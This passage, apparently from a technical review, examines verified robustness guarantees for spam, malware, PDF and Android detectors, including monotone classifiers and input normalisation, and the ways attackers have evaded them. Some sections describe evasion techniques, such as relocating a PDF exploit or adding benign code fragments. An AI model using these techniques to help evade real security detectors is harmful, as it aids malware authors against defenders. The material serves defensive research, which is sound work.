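The data's bias towards young spam accounts could make the guarantees seem to reduce detection less than they otherwise would. Chen and colleagues treat account age as a high-cost feature, so stability, high confidence and redundancy do not restrict it. Monotonicity requires the classifier to rate younger accounts as more suspicious, which agrees with the bias. A classifier can therefore satisfy all these properties while relying heavily on age. If spammers used older accounts, the classifier would have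 to rely more on low-cost features, and restricting those features would probably reduce detection further.

Hays and colleagues also trained a random forest on nine other collections of Twitter accounts, using only basic counts such as followers and tweets. It correctly classified about 71% of new accounts from those collections but only 56% of accounts from this one, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on labelled data from one source evidently does little to help detect bots from another.

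### Baselines, validation and missing measurements

The account baseline is weaker than it should be because some important features were missing from the data, and Lee and his co-authors no longer had them. Without these features, Chen and colleagues got a false positive rate of 6%. The low weight on malicious examples reduced this to around 2% on the training data, but it also makes the classifier miss more spam. According to Hays and colleagues, the best published classifier for this dataset is about 99% accurate. Adding the guarantees to a classifier that accurate might reduce its performance by more, or by less.

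For accounts and web pages, Chen and colleagues also used the training set for validation, and kept the version of each classifier with the highest AUC on it. The test set remained separate, so this does not inflate the published results. If anything, it makes them worse, because the version that fits the training data best may be overfitted. It also adds some noise to comparisons between classifiers.

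They trained no combined classifier for links, the largest dataset and the one where enforcing a single property already reduced performance the most. The evidence that one classifier can satisfy several properties with a reasonable loss of performance therefore comes from the two smaller datasets. None of the four link classifiers happened to satisfy all four properties, and only the one trained for monotonicity was monotone.

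The most important missing figure is the success rate of an attack. Chen and colleagues report how many unaltered inputs each classifier detects and which properties it satisfies, but not how many spam accounts would escape detection after one cheap change or after eight. Without this figure, we cannot tell whether the combined account classifier, which starts 5.4 points behind the baseline, would overtake it under attack. Their verifier could have provided the answer with little modification. If the first input is fixed to a real spam account and only its cheap features may vary, the same integer program finds the lowest score the spammer can reach.

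*Beyond Robustness* (2021) objects that properties covering the whole feature space are "overly conservative" because they ignore how likely each input is. It says that no ordinary or robust models passed the stability check except those trained to pass it, which is slightly overstated, since some logic ensembles trained for other properties also passed. It proposes instead identifying the part of the feature space where a classifier is stable. This can be useful for classifiers a defender already has, and it avoids sacrificing accuracy to fix violations that no real account could produce. But an attacker may be able to move into the part the analysis leaves out, so the defender needs to know how hard that is.

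### Reruns and later use

Only one of the property results has an independent rerun whose published error rates can be compared directly with the originals. Fu and colleagues retrained the small neighbourhood classifiers for their comparison with REGLO and got noticeably different error rates.

| Task | Original (true / false positive rate) | Rerun (true / false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking pages | 100% / 0.3% | 98.4% / 2.2% |
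| Spam links | 97.1% / 2.8% | 99.4% / 5.8% |

Different data splits, training settings or limits could explain this. For links, the two classifiers may also have a similar trade-off between detection and false alarms and differ only in where they fall on it. For cryptojacking pages, however, the rerun is worse on both measures. How much a guarantee reduces performance seems to vary considerably between training runs, and the original evaluation used only one run per setting, so it cannot measure this variation.

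Calzavara and colleagues later used the same account and link datasets, but checked only local versions of the properties. Chen and colleagues mention online fraud as an application, but none of their datasets includes fraud. More recent work on monotone classifiers, such as that by Gimenez and colleagues, has focused on malware.

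## Monotone detectors for malware and PDF files

Monotonicity has been used longest in malware detection, and at least one company has built it into a commercial antivirus product. The detectors described here need no verifier because their design prevents the score from falling when a feature increases. A defender who retrains every month can therefore rely on the same proof for each new version. The loss in detection has ranged from moderate to severe, depending on which features the detector uses and how it combines them.

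### Non-negative weights

The simplest monotone detector is a linear model with no negative weights, like the monotone phone-app detector in the earlier table. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) train such models by ordinary gradient descent and set any negative weight to zero after each step. The starting value (the bias) must be negative, or the detector would flag every file.

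A neural network is also monotone if no layer has a negative weight. Each unit in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. If a feature increases, no unit in the first layer can decrease, so no unit in the second layer can decrease, and so on up to the score. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tested such networks on yes-or-no features and then relaxed the restriction to recover accuracy, but the relaxed networks are no longer guaranteed to be monotone.

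If only the final layer has non-negative weights, an attacker may still be able to lower the score by adding content. Fleshman and colleagues write that the method works in this case as long as the final layer's inputs are never negative, but this only guarantees that the score rises with those inputs, which may fall when content is added. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer starts at 2 and loses 1 for each harmless function in the program, stopping at zero. If its weight in the final layer is positive, each added harmless function lowers the score until the unit reaches zero. The network with a non-negative output layer that Herzog and colleagues evaded had this weakness.

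In their experiments, Fleshman and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model but allowed only additions. They report that evasion fell to zero for spam and almost zero for malware. The remaining evasions were against MalConv, a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input. MalConv pads every file to 2.1 million bytes with a special end-of-file value, and anything an attacker appends replaces some of this padding. Appending is therefore a substitution in the network's input, and non-negative weights guarantee robustness only to additions. *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) cites three later studies in which appended content still evaded MalConv with non-negative weights.

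Their own detector, Mal2GCN, represents a Windows program as a graph with one node per function and a link wherever one function calls another. Each function has a list of counts for 500 library calls and 500 text strings. A network with non-negative weights mixes each function's list with those of its neighbours, averages the results over all functions and computes a score. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that the detector is "theoretically robust" against added code. This is true for strings added inside existing functions, as long as the graph stays the same, but new functions can lower the average. If one of the averaged values is 0.6 for a program with ten functions, an attacker can lower it to 0.3 by adding ten functions that call only one another and contain none of the 1,000 listed items.

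### Ordered leaves and positive slopes

A boosted tree ensemble is monotone if every tree in it is, and XGBoost makes each tree monotone by passing limits on the leaf values down the tree. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues used this feature in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*.

Suppose a tree first splits programs by whether they start another process, and the best values are 0.2 for those that don't and 0.6 for those that do, which is the right order. The tree then splits the programs that start no process by whether they delete registry keys, and those that do would get 0.9. A program that deletes registry keys could then lower its value from 0.9 to 0.6 by starting a process. XGBoost prevents this by setting a limit at the first split, say 0.4. Leaves for programs that start no process must have values of at most 0.4, and leaves for programs that start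 one must have values of at least 0.4.

This rule excludes some trees that are monotone. The value of 0.9 would be safe if programs that did both things got 1.0, but the rule would still exclude the tree because no single limit allows 0.9 on the lower side and 0.6 on the upper side. XGBoost could still represent these scores by splitting on registry keys first.

For numerical features, a network can compute the slope of the score instead of the score itself. Let h be an ordinary network whose last step, such as an exponential, makes its output positive. For a single feature, the score is

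F(x) = b + ∫₀ˣ h(t) dt.

This function increases with x for any weights of h, so the weights need no restriction. With several features, a detector can apply such a function to each one and combine the results with non-negative weights. The generalised monotonic neural network in the comparison on Twitter data is based on this idea. This approach offers little to the many malware detectors that use only binary features, because a function of a binary feature takes at most two values.

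### Max pooling

Herzog and colleagues restrict much less of the network in MalSets, their Android detector that keeps the largest number in each position across an app's strings. This step is called max pooling. Each string gives 200 numbers, none of them negative, and a final layer with non-negative weights turns the 200 maximums into a score. Here is an invented example with two positions:

| String in the app | Position 1 | Position 2 |
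|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Address of a criminal's server | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Calendar function | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Map library | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let the score be twice the first maximum plus the second, minus 2. A malicious app with the first two strings has maximums of 0.9 and 0.8, so it scores 0.6 and the detector flags it. Adding the calendar and the map changes neither maximum.

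The network that produces these numbers can have negative weights because it processes each string separately, so adding a string cannot change the numbers for the other strings. Only the 200 weights in the final layer must be non-negative.

Adding up non-negative numbers would also be monotone, but the values of harmless strings would accumulate. With sums, the malicious app scores 1.1, while a harmless app with ten calendar strings and ten map strings scores 10. With maximums, the harmless app scores −1.1. This matters because the number of strings in an app ranges from zero to 36,265, with a median of 199. In practice, MalSets did only modestly better with maximums (an F1 score of 38.4%) than with sums (36.3%), probably because training can give harmless strings values near zero.

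### What no monotone detector can separate

Like every monotone detector, these designs cannot flag a malicious sample x without also flagging every benign sample y with x ≤ y. For yes-or-no features, x ≤ y means that y has every feature x has. Monotonicity gives F(x) ≤ F(y), so if x's score reaches the detection threshold, y's does too, whatever the threshold.

If a monotone detector catches a given set of malicious samples, it must also flag every benign sample that contains at least one of them, which sets a lower limit on its false alarms. A detector with no false alarms can catch only malware that no benign sample contains. On a fixed collection of files, a monotone detector can reach the lower limit exactly by flagging every file that contains one of the chosen malicious samples, but this would amount to memorising the collection and would probably catch little new malware.

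The loss depends on how many benign samples contain the malware, as well as on the share of malware contained in benign samples. If 300 of 1,000 malicious samples all fit inside one huge benign app, a detector can catch them by accepting one false alarm. If each fits inside 50 different benign apps, catching them could cause a large number of false alarms.

As in the ticketing app example, an unconstrained detector can tell x from y only by the extra content in y, which an attacker could add to x. The detections lost to monotonicity are therefore ones that an attacker could have undone by adding content, but the defender loses them even when nobody attacks.

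### A million Windows programs

Incer and colleagues measured this loss in 2018 on 1.1 million Windows programs. The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered 2011 to 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it.

They started from about 200,000 yes-or-no features in 13 categories and asked which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They dropped five categories, including network addresses and header data, and redefined several others:

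- **File operations.** Features such as "opened at least 32 files" replaced plain counts. An attacker can easily open more files, but opening fewer may break the malware.
- **Packers.** These tools hide a program's contents. A single feature records whether the program uses any packer, so switching from one packer to another changes nothing.
- **Imported libraries.** One feature covers a library whether the program loads it at the start or while running, because attackers can easily swap the two.
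- **Signatures.** The feature is 1 if a particular trusted company has *not* signed the program. Removing a signature raises it, and Incer and colleagues assume that attackers cannot obtain a new one.

About 100,000 features remained. This filtering applied by hand the first condition of the robustness theorem, that the attacker's changes must never lower a feature.

Incer and colleagues split their data by time, unlike the random splits in the Twitter experiments. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone model caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary model with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points, or about a sixth of the ordinary model's detections, the cost of security. But the monotone model also used fewer features, and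 Incer and colleagues did not train an ordinary model on the reduced set, so some of the loss may come from the discarded features rather than the monotonicity constraint.

The monotone model became less accurate over time despite its guarantee. The version trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57.1% of malware immediately afterwards and 44.3% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary model's detection rate fell from 68.1% to 46.6%, so its lead shrank from 11.0 points to 2.3. But the ordinary model trained in February 2014 was still 12 points ahead in June.

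Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a program if either the monotone model or the ordinary model flags it. They set the monotone model to a false positive rate of about 0.5% and the combination to about 1%. Without an attack, the combination caught 75.2% of malware on average over the five dates, slightly more than the ordinary model alone. The monotone part caught 56.0%, and adding content to a program cannot undo those detections. This guaranteed detection rate is about six points lower than that of the monotone model alone, because the two models have to share the allowed false positives. For many defenders, the combination is the better choice.

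### From execution logs to Microsoft Defender

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to the log of a program's actions while it runs. New lines in the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so malware cannot reduce its score by adding harmless actions. Once the detector flags a program, nothing the program does later can reverse the decision, so an antivirus product can stop it immediately. The paper claims stable and interpretable results for monotone neural networks. A harmless program's score can never fall either, which probably gives programs that run for days more chances to cause a false alarm.

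Inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues, Microsoft deployed monotone linear models in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It later reported that it had three such models in use, and that one of them blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month where no other model did. Microsoft acknowledged that the monotone models detect less malware overall, and it runs them alongside ordinary models.

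Microsoft reported these figures itself and gave no false positive rate, so some of the 200,000 monthly blocks may have been false alarms. Microsoft combines its models in a stacked ensemble, in which another model makes the final decision from all their scores. Unlike the either-or rule, this does not automatically preserve the guarantee. Added content can lower the ordinary models' scores, and the final score may fall with them unless a high monotone score is enough on its own to flag the file.

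Microsoft's experience also weakens the assumption about signatures, because several malware families carried valid ones, often after attackers posed as real businesses to get certificates. Incer and colleagues trust only companies that have signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their data, and they checked the list by hand. That would exclude a new impostor, but malware signed with a key stolen from a listed company would still get a lower score. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem by ignoring signatures.

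### PDF files

Attackers have defeated monotone PDF detectors with a simple change that is not an addition. In an example from Chen and colleagues' PDF work, one branch of a file's object tree holds the pages and another holds a JavaScript exploit that runs when the file opens. Their detectors use 3,514 of the path features described earlier.

Chen and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees on about 13,000 files and compared them with neural networks. Some of the networks used verified training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss over all the changes that a guarantee should cover. The last three columns of the table give the share of malicious test files that provably stay flagged after any change of the given kind.

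| Classifier | Accuracy | False positive rate | Any insertions | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 99.04% | 1.78% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Network trained for any insertions | 99.14% | 1.93% | 99.2% | 62.7% | 6.1% |
| Network trained for insertions or deletions in one branch | 99.74% | 0.56% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
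| Network trained for all three of these | 99.15% | 1.89% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

The monotone trees have high overall accuracy, but they flag about 48 of the 2,698 benign test files, while the ordinary network flags two. Their figure for insertions is, if anything, too low, because it is the overall accuracy, which includes errors on benign files. The error rates imply that the trees miss about 11 of 3,448 malicious files, so the guarantee should cover about 99.7% of malicious files.

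The network trained to be robust to any insertions has nearly the same false positive rate as the monotone trees. Its guarantee covers only malicious files, but if every enlarged version of a malicious file must stay flagged, any benign file that contains it must be flagged too. The similar rates suggest that most of the false alarms come from the guarantee rather than the training method.

The monotone trees do far worse than the ordinary network when an attacker deletes content. An ordinary network can treat the absence of typical benign content as suspicious, and deletions do not remove that evidence. A monotone detector can rely only on the presence of suspicious content, which may all be in one branch. The 7.7% figure overstates the danger because some deletions remove the exploit itself, which makes "benign" the right answer.

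An attack with full knowledge of the monotone trees shows the same problem. It found an evading feature vector for every malicious test file, with at most 15 changes per file. When Chen and colleagues built the corresponding PDFs, none was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the exploit.

They then designed an attack that moves the exploit to another place where the PDF reader will still run it. The move removes some paths from the tree and adds others, so monotonicity gives no protection. Combined with deletions, this attack eventually evaded the 100-tree model on every file tested. No file needed more than ten feature changes, and at least one needed only a single change. An adapted attack on the network trained to resist insertions or deletions in one branch needed at least 263 changes. The network with all three guarantees still detected 44% of the files after three weeks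 of attack.

Attackers can also start from a benign PDF and insert the exploit. The monotone trees flagged 48.8% of 250 such files, and the ordinary network flagged none. Monotonicity does not guarantee that the trees catch every such file, because the new file contains the exploit but may lack other features of the original malicious file. It must score at least as high as the exploit's features would alone, but that score may be below the threshold.

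### MalSets and the older designs on Android

The 2026 preprint by Herzog and colleagues compares several monotone designs on the same 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, when about one app in ten was malicious. Each month, they updated the detector with correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those with the least certain predictions. The table shows F1 scores without any attack.

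| Design | Unconstrained | Monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| Max pooling with 10,000 chosen strings | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Max pooling with all strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |

All these scores are low. A detector with an F1 score of 38% could, for example, catch 38 of 100 malicious apps and raise 62 false alarms. The monotone neural network scores 13.1%, which is lower than the score of about 17% from flagging every app.

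MalSets is clearly the best of the monotone detectors with published F1 scores in this table, but it is only about level with the ordinary neural network. The best earlier unconstrained detector reached 43.6%, so the preprint's claim of "state-of-the-art performance" is generous. The version with 10,000 strings has a slightly smaller relative loss than MalSets, contrary to Herzog and colleagues' claim that MalSets has the smallest.

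The two max-pooling designs differ in their vocabulary. Older detectors use a fixed list of strings and ignore all others, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. MalSets has an open vocabulary. A ready-made text encoder from OpenAI turns any string into 3,072 numbers, and similar strings get similar numbers. The linguistic information it captures does not seem to matter much, since the unconstrained version of MalSets did just as well with a simple method that only records short runs of characters.

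Herzog and colleagues argue that the open vocabulary helps a monotone detector by reducing containment. With 10,000 strings, 32% of the malware is contained, meaning that a single benign app has every feature of the malicious one. (Their wording is loose, but only this reading makes sense of the figure.) The share falls to 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all of them. Two apps may request the same permissions and use the same common functions, but the malicious one usually also has web addresses and component names that the benign one lacks.

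A larger vocabulary can never increase containment. If a benign app contains all of a malicious app's strings, it also contains whichever of those strings are in a smaller vocabulary. But the extra strings only help detection if they are evidence of malice. A name that occurs in one malicious app and nowhere else prevents containment without helping to detect other malicious apps. The F1 scores suggest that many of the extra strings are of this kind. With the same text encoder, monotone max pooling scored 38.6% with 100,000 strings and 38.4% with all of them, although containment fell from 14% to 3%. A version with 100,000 strings and no text encoder scored higher, at 40.5%. The open vocabulary did make the detector's confidence a better guide to which of its predictions were right.

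### Attacks on the Android detectors

Herzog and colleagues attacked the detectors by adding up to 100 code fragments to each malicious app, drawn from a bank of 33,280 fragments from benign apps. At each step, a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, adds the fragment that lowers the score most. This attack succeeded on at least 95.7% of the detected malware for every unconstrained detector except RAMDA, where it succeeded on 64.4%. Even adding fragments at random, with no knowledge of the features, succeeded 62.3% of the time on average across the unconstrained detectors.

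No attack succeeded against MalSets or any other fully monotone detector. This was certain in advance, because the attackers could only add content and the theorem guarantees that adding content cannot evade these detectors. The results confirm that the software works as designed, but they are not evidence about attackers who remove, replace or hide content.

The results under attack are more informative. If every malicious app in the test uses the white-box attack and the detectors never learn from the altered apps, the F1 score of MalSets' unconstrained twin falls from 48.1% to 2.3%, while MalSets stays at 38.4%. The gap nearly closes if the altered apps are among those that analysts label each month and attackers stop as soon as the detector calls their app benign. The twin then scores 36.7%. If attackers continue until the detector is also confident enough not to send the app to an analyst,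 the twin scores 30.3%.

A defender with 400 reliable labels a month may therefore prefer the unconstrained detector unless most malware authors use such attacks. Without those labels, MalSets is much safer. A defender could also combine the two detectors, as Incer and colleagues did with their Windows models, but Herzog and colleagues do not test this.

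## What the properties leave out

Verification guarantees only the properties that the defender wrote down. An attacker may have options that the defender overlooked or misjudged, and some useful requirements do not fit the form that booster-fixer training can enforce.

### Which properties the training can enforce

Booster-fixer training handles properties of the form

for all x₁, …, xₖ: if μ(x₁, …, xₖ), then ν(F(x₁), …, F(xₖ)).

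Here μ is a condition on the inputs and ν is a condition on their scores. Chen and colleagues also require that the scores ν allows form a convex set, meaning that if ν allows two lists of scores, it also allows every list on the straight line between them. For monotonicity, k is 2 and ν is F(x₁) ≤ F(x₂), which is convex.

The projection step needs this condition. Scores are sums of activation values, so a convex condition on the scores is also a convex condition on the activation values. This means there is a single nearest set of allowed values, which can be found by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

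None of the five properties requires the classifier to flag anything. A minimum score for certain inputs would fill this gap and belongs to the same class of properties, although Chen and colleagues do not try it. For example, a defender could require a score of at least 2 for every account that is less than a week old, has fewer than 50 followers and puts links in at least 90% of its tweets. This requirement would also rule out dividing all the scores by a large enough constant.

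However, if a classifier with a minimum score must also be stable in the link share with constant 1, every week-old account with fewer than 50 followers scores at least 1 whatever it posts, so the classifier flags honest newcomers too. Minimum scores can also contradict other requirements, since setting all activation values to zero no longer satisfies all of them. When requirements contradict each other, training reports failure.

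The weaker confidence-based robustness of Athavale and colleagues is outside the class because the set of score pairs it allows is not convex. For changes that are easy for an attacker to make, it requires that the two labels agree or that the classifier is unsure about at least one of them. With a confidence threshold of 0.98, an input and its altered version may score 5 and −3, because −3 is not a confident "benign", or 3 and −5, because 3 is not a confident "malicious". The midpoint of these two pairs is 4 and −4, which is not allowed because the labels disagree and both are confident.

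The fixer could repair the pair (4, −4) by lowering the first score to just under 3.89 or raising the second to just above −3.89. The two repairs are equally small, so there is no single nearest point. Twenty such counterexamples give more than a million combinations of repairs, some of which may contradict the other constraints. A quadratic program can encode only one combination at a time.

The defender can instead enforce a stricter convex condition, such as requiring the two scores to differ by less than 7.78. This also forbids a harmless drop from 9 to 1. High confidence and redundancy are also either-or statements, so the training enforces a maximum score decrease in their place.

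### Who decides what is expensive

A person has to decide which properties are worth proving with the solver. Chen and colleagues chose the monotone directions based on what looks suspicious and what costs attackers money.

To find out what is expensive, they collected 6,125 underground forum posts offering Twitter accounts for sale. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost over five times as much on average as those with longer names. Accounts whose sellers did not mention the length were the cheapest, at $148. Prices also rose with the number of followers, between 500 and 250,000. They used these results to set the required directions for name length and followers, and to count name length as low-cost only from five characters up.

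The other directions came from judgement or from the training data. Chen and colleagues considered it suspicious to follow many accounts or post many links, and reasoned that spammers often need new accounts because blocklists catch the old ones. For spam links, they took the directions from differences between malicious and benign links in the dataset.

The price study is better evidence than intuition alone, but its figures come from advertisements, which may not match what buyers paid. The averages also do not separate name length from other qualities, so accounts with short names may cost more partly because they are older or have more followers. Most sellers did not mention name length.

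The study also priced whole accounts. A spammer who already has an account would pay only for the 600 extra followers, which could cost much less than the price difference between two accounts.

### When prices or platform rules change

A proof about F stays true when prices change, but it may no longer protect against anything that matters. Suppose followers become almost free. Monotonicity still prevents extra followers from raising the score, but they can lower it, so a spammer can benefit from buying them. Stability, high confidence and redundancy do not limit this benefit, because followers still count as high-cost.

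In the toy classifier, a spammer with 900 followers has to cut the link share from 90% to below 30% to evade detection. With 1,500 followers, cutting it to just under 60% is enough.

Platforms can cause such changes suddenly. Twitter decided which accounts received a verification badge until late 2022, when it began selling the badge for about $8 a month. The badge is not among the 15 account features, but a defender who had included it as a high-cost feature would have had to reclassify it.

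Gimenez and colleagues likewise say their malware guarantee holds only if defenders keep their analysis of attackers' abilities up to date. A defender who moves followers to the low-cost list can run the verifier on the existing classifier to check whether it still satisfies the high confidence property. If it doesn't, the defender has to retrain it, which is harder.

A defender could also include prices in the property itself, by requiring that no change costing less than $100 lowers the score by more than 3.89. This property fits the supported class, because the price is a condition on the inputs and the limit on the scores is convex. It would also make the assumption about prices explicit, so that the defender could update it. But the defender would need a price for each change to an existing account, which the forum posts do not provide.

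### Features that move together

Monotonicity compares inputs that differ in only one feature, but no real action changes some features alone. For example, Chen and colleagues require the score to rise with the number of accounts a user follows. Following another account also changes the ratio of accounts followed to followers, a feature with no required direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover that action.

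Here is an invented example. A spammer follows 900 accounts and has 300 followers, so the ratio is 3. The spammer then follows another 600 accounts, which raises the ratio to 5. Suppose the classifier contains these two clauses:

- accounts followed ≥ 1,000 → +0.3
- ratio ≥ 4 → −0.8

The classifier is monotone in the number of accounts followed, and the verifier would confirm this. But following 600 more accounts lowers the score by 0.5.

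The same problem arises whenever two accounts have the same number of followers but follow different numbers of users. Their ratios also differ, so no two real accounts differ only in the number of users they follow, except accounts without followers, for which the ratio is undefined. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it mostly compares feature vectors that cannot both describe real accounts.

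Letting followers change as well does not help. To keep the ratio the same, both counts must rise together, but the score has to rise with one and fall with the other. Monotonicity therefore does not determine whether the score rises or falls overall.

The ratio also weakens the guarantee based on the price study. If the spammer who follows 900 accounts has 200 followers instead of 300, the ratio is 4.5 and the second clause lowers the score by 0.8. The cheaper account could then look less suspicious than the more expensive one. Training probably won't produce such a clause if high ratios are typical of spammers, but that depends on the data, and a global guarantee is supposed to remove that dependence.

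The simplest fix is to require the score to rise with the ratio too. Following more accounts or losing followers then changes both features in the same direction. Two other features record how the number of accounts followed varies from day to day. The score isn't required to rise or fall with these either, and a burst of following can change both.

A more reliable approach is to write the property about an action and let every feature the action affects change with it. The condition on the scores stays the same, so the property still fits the supported class. The verifier would need extra constraints to exclude impossible combinations of the two counts and the ratio. With ten cut-offs for each of these three features, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations of ranges, which is manageable.

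Spam links have a similar problem. The score must rise with the size of the network that a link belongs to, but it may rise or fall with the density of connections in that network. Adding a server with a single connection usually raises the size and lowers the density. Cryptojacking pages are less affected because the score must rise with all seven features. An extra web worker may also increase the number of messages between threads, but monotonicity covers both increases.

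Network intrusion detectors face this problem too, because many use statistical summaries of traffic. In *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual attacks on feature vectors ignore rules that real traffic must obey. For example, a detector may use the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size, any two of which determine the third.

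### Several cheap changes at once

The high confidence property in the experiments covers a change to only one low-cost feature, but a spammer can easily change several. Suppose a spam account scores 4.0. Cutting its link share lowers the score by 3.0, and rewriting its profile lowers it by 2.0. Either change alone leaves the account detected, but together they lower its score to −1.0, and it escapes detection.

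Even if changing any one low-cost feature can lower a score by at most 3.89, only detections that score about 31 or more are certain to still be detected after all eight are changed.

A single action can affect most of these features. If the 350 harmless tweets from the earlier example contain no links or mentions, they usually change six of the eight features, in three of the four redundancy groups. Redundancy across all four groups would cover these six changes, but the spammer could then rewrite the profile description and change the fourth group too.

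Even a guarantee for all eight low-cost features would not cover the 350 tweets. Another account feature measures how similar a user's tweets are to one another, and Chen and colleagues do not list it as low-cost. A spammer who has posted the same text many times lowers this similarity by adding varied, harmless tweets. The properties for low-cost features assume that all other features stay fixed, so they do not apply to the resulting account.

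The defender could add tweet similarity to the low-cost list and let all nine features change together. The verifier can already check this, and the limit on the scores has the same form. Nobody has published its effect on the detection rate. Only six features would remain high-cost, and spammers can also change four of those to some extent, because they describe whom the account follows.

### Mapping equivalent inputs to one form

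Another approach is to remove the differences an attacker can introduce before the input reaches the classifier. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Learning against Logical Adversaries*, call this normalize-and-predict. The defender lists the changes an attacker can make, sorts inputs into groups whose members the attacker can turn into one another, and picks one representative per group. A normaliser program replaces each input with its representative, both in training and in use. The attacker then can't change the output by switching between members of a group, whatever classifier the defender uses.

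Wang and colleagues applied this to Windows programs described by 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each system function a program might call. They looked for interchangeable functions using four naming patterns, which gave about 2,000 groups. For example, several libraries contain the same memory-copying function, *memcpy*, and many functions have a second version whose name ends in "Ex". The normaliser replaces each group with one feature that is 1 if the program uses any function in the group. The largest group has 23 functions, so about 8.4 million combinations all become 1.

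Discarding information in this way might seem to reduce accuracy, and on unaltered programs it can. Suppose most malware uses one version of a function and most harmless software uses another. The difference helps detection until attackers switch versions. But Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, the 2022 version of the work, prove that merging such inputs does not reduce the best possible robust accuracy. This is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that no allowed change can move to another label. The argument is as follows:

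1. If an attacker can turn x into z and back, the attacker can reach the same inputs from both.
2. If a classifier is robust at x, all these inputs have the same label, so it is also robust at z.
3. If it is not robust at x, it is not robust at z either, and neither counts towards robust accuracy. No robust input can lead to them, so giving them one common label loses nothing.
4. Some classifier with the best robust accuracy therefore gives every group a single label.

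This works only for changes that the attacker can reverse. Merging inputs connected by one-way changes can greatly reduce accuracy. In an example from the 2020 paper, the attacker can change an input that makes up 2% of the data into either of two others, which make up 49% each and have different labels. Merging all three gives them the same label, which is right for only about half of the data. A classifier that labels the two common inputs correctly has a robust accuracy of 98%, even though it is not robust on the rare one.

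Wang and colleagues therefore normalise substitutions and handle additions with adversarial training, which provides no guarantee. They tested this on balanced samples of malicious and benign programs. The first three numeric columns show the share of malware missed.

| Detector | No attack | Attack used in training | Stronger attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.2% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
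| Trained against additions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 75.8% | 10.7% |
| Trained against additions and substitutions | 5.8% | 6.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalised, then trained against additions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

("Attack used in training" refers to the third detector. The stronger attack was too slow to use in training.)

The third detector did well against the attack it had trained on, but missed more than a quarter of the malware under the stronger one. Normalisation prevented this, because its protection does not depend on which attacks the defender tried. Training with normalisation was also about ten times faster.

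But all four false positive rates are very high. The normalised detector would raise about 19,000 more false alarms per million benign programs than the ordinary one. Its lower miss rate without an attack may simply come from flagging more programs.

The 5.5% is also a measurement rather than a guarantee, since a better attack that adds functions might succeed more often. Wang and colleagues reject monotone classifiers as too narrow, because they resist only additions and protect only one class. But malicious programs are the class a malware detector needs to protect, and monotonicity combines well with feature normalisation. Adding a function can only switch a group's feature on, and replacing one function with another from the same group leaves it on. A monotone classifier on the normalised features would therefore guarantee resistance to both changes in any combination. It might also raise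 more false alarms, because merging features makes a benign program more likely to have every feature of a malicious one.

The guarantee covers only the equivalences in the list of groups. If the list wrongly treats two functions as equivalent, the detector loses some information but the guarantee still holds. If the list misses a real equivalence, an attacker can exploit it, for example by writing a private version of a listed function so that the program no longer calls any function in the group. Wang and colleagues assume that attacker and defender know the same list of changes, and argue that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against unknown changes.

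Normalisation also helps little with the easily changed features of Twitter accounts. If a spammer can set the link share to any value, all those values belong to one group, and replacing them with a representative amounts to deleting the feature. That would lose detections, as dropping the easily changed spam-link features did.

### New attacks and new rules

All these guarantees start from an input and limit how altering it can change the classifier's output. A new kind of attack may not resemble an altered version of anything the classifier detects. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four network intrusion detectors on both altered and unfamiliar attacks. Under the strongest alterations tested, the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks. When Zaro withheld whole families of attacks from training, average detection of those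 families was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost and below 26% for two neural networks. These are test results, but a proof about altered inputs would not cover new families of attacks either.

*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, a 2025 paper by Flood's group, considers both ordinary variation in traffic and deliberate attempts to hide an attack. It also warns that research models trained on limited datasets tend to overfit. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents software for specifying and verifying machine learning models, says that research has concentrated on a few properties, above all local robustness. The standard language for stating properties of neural networks reflects this focus, which makes other properties harder to write, and the paper calls for more expressive languages.

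### Poisoned training data

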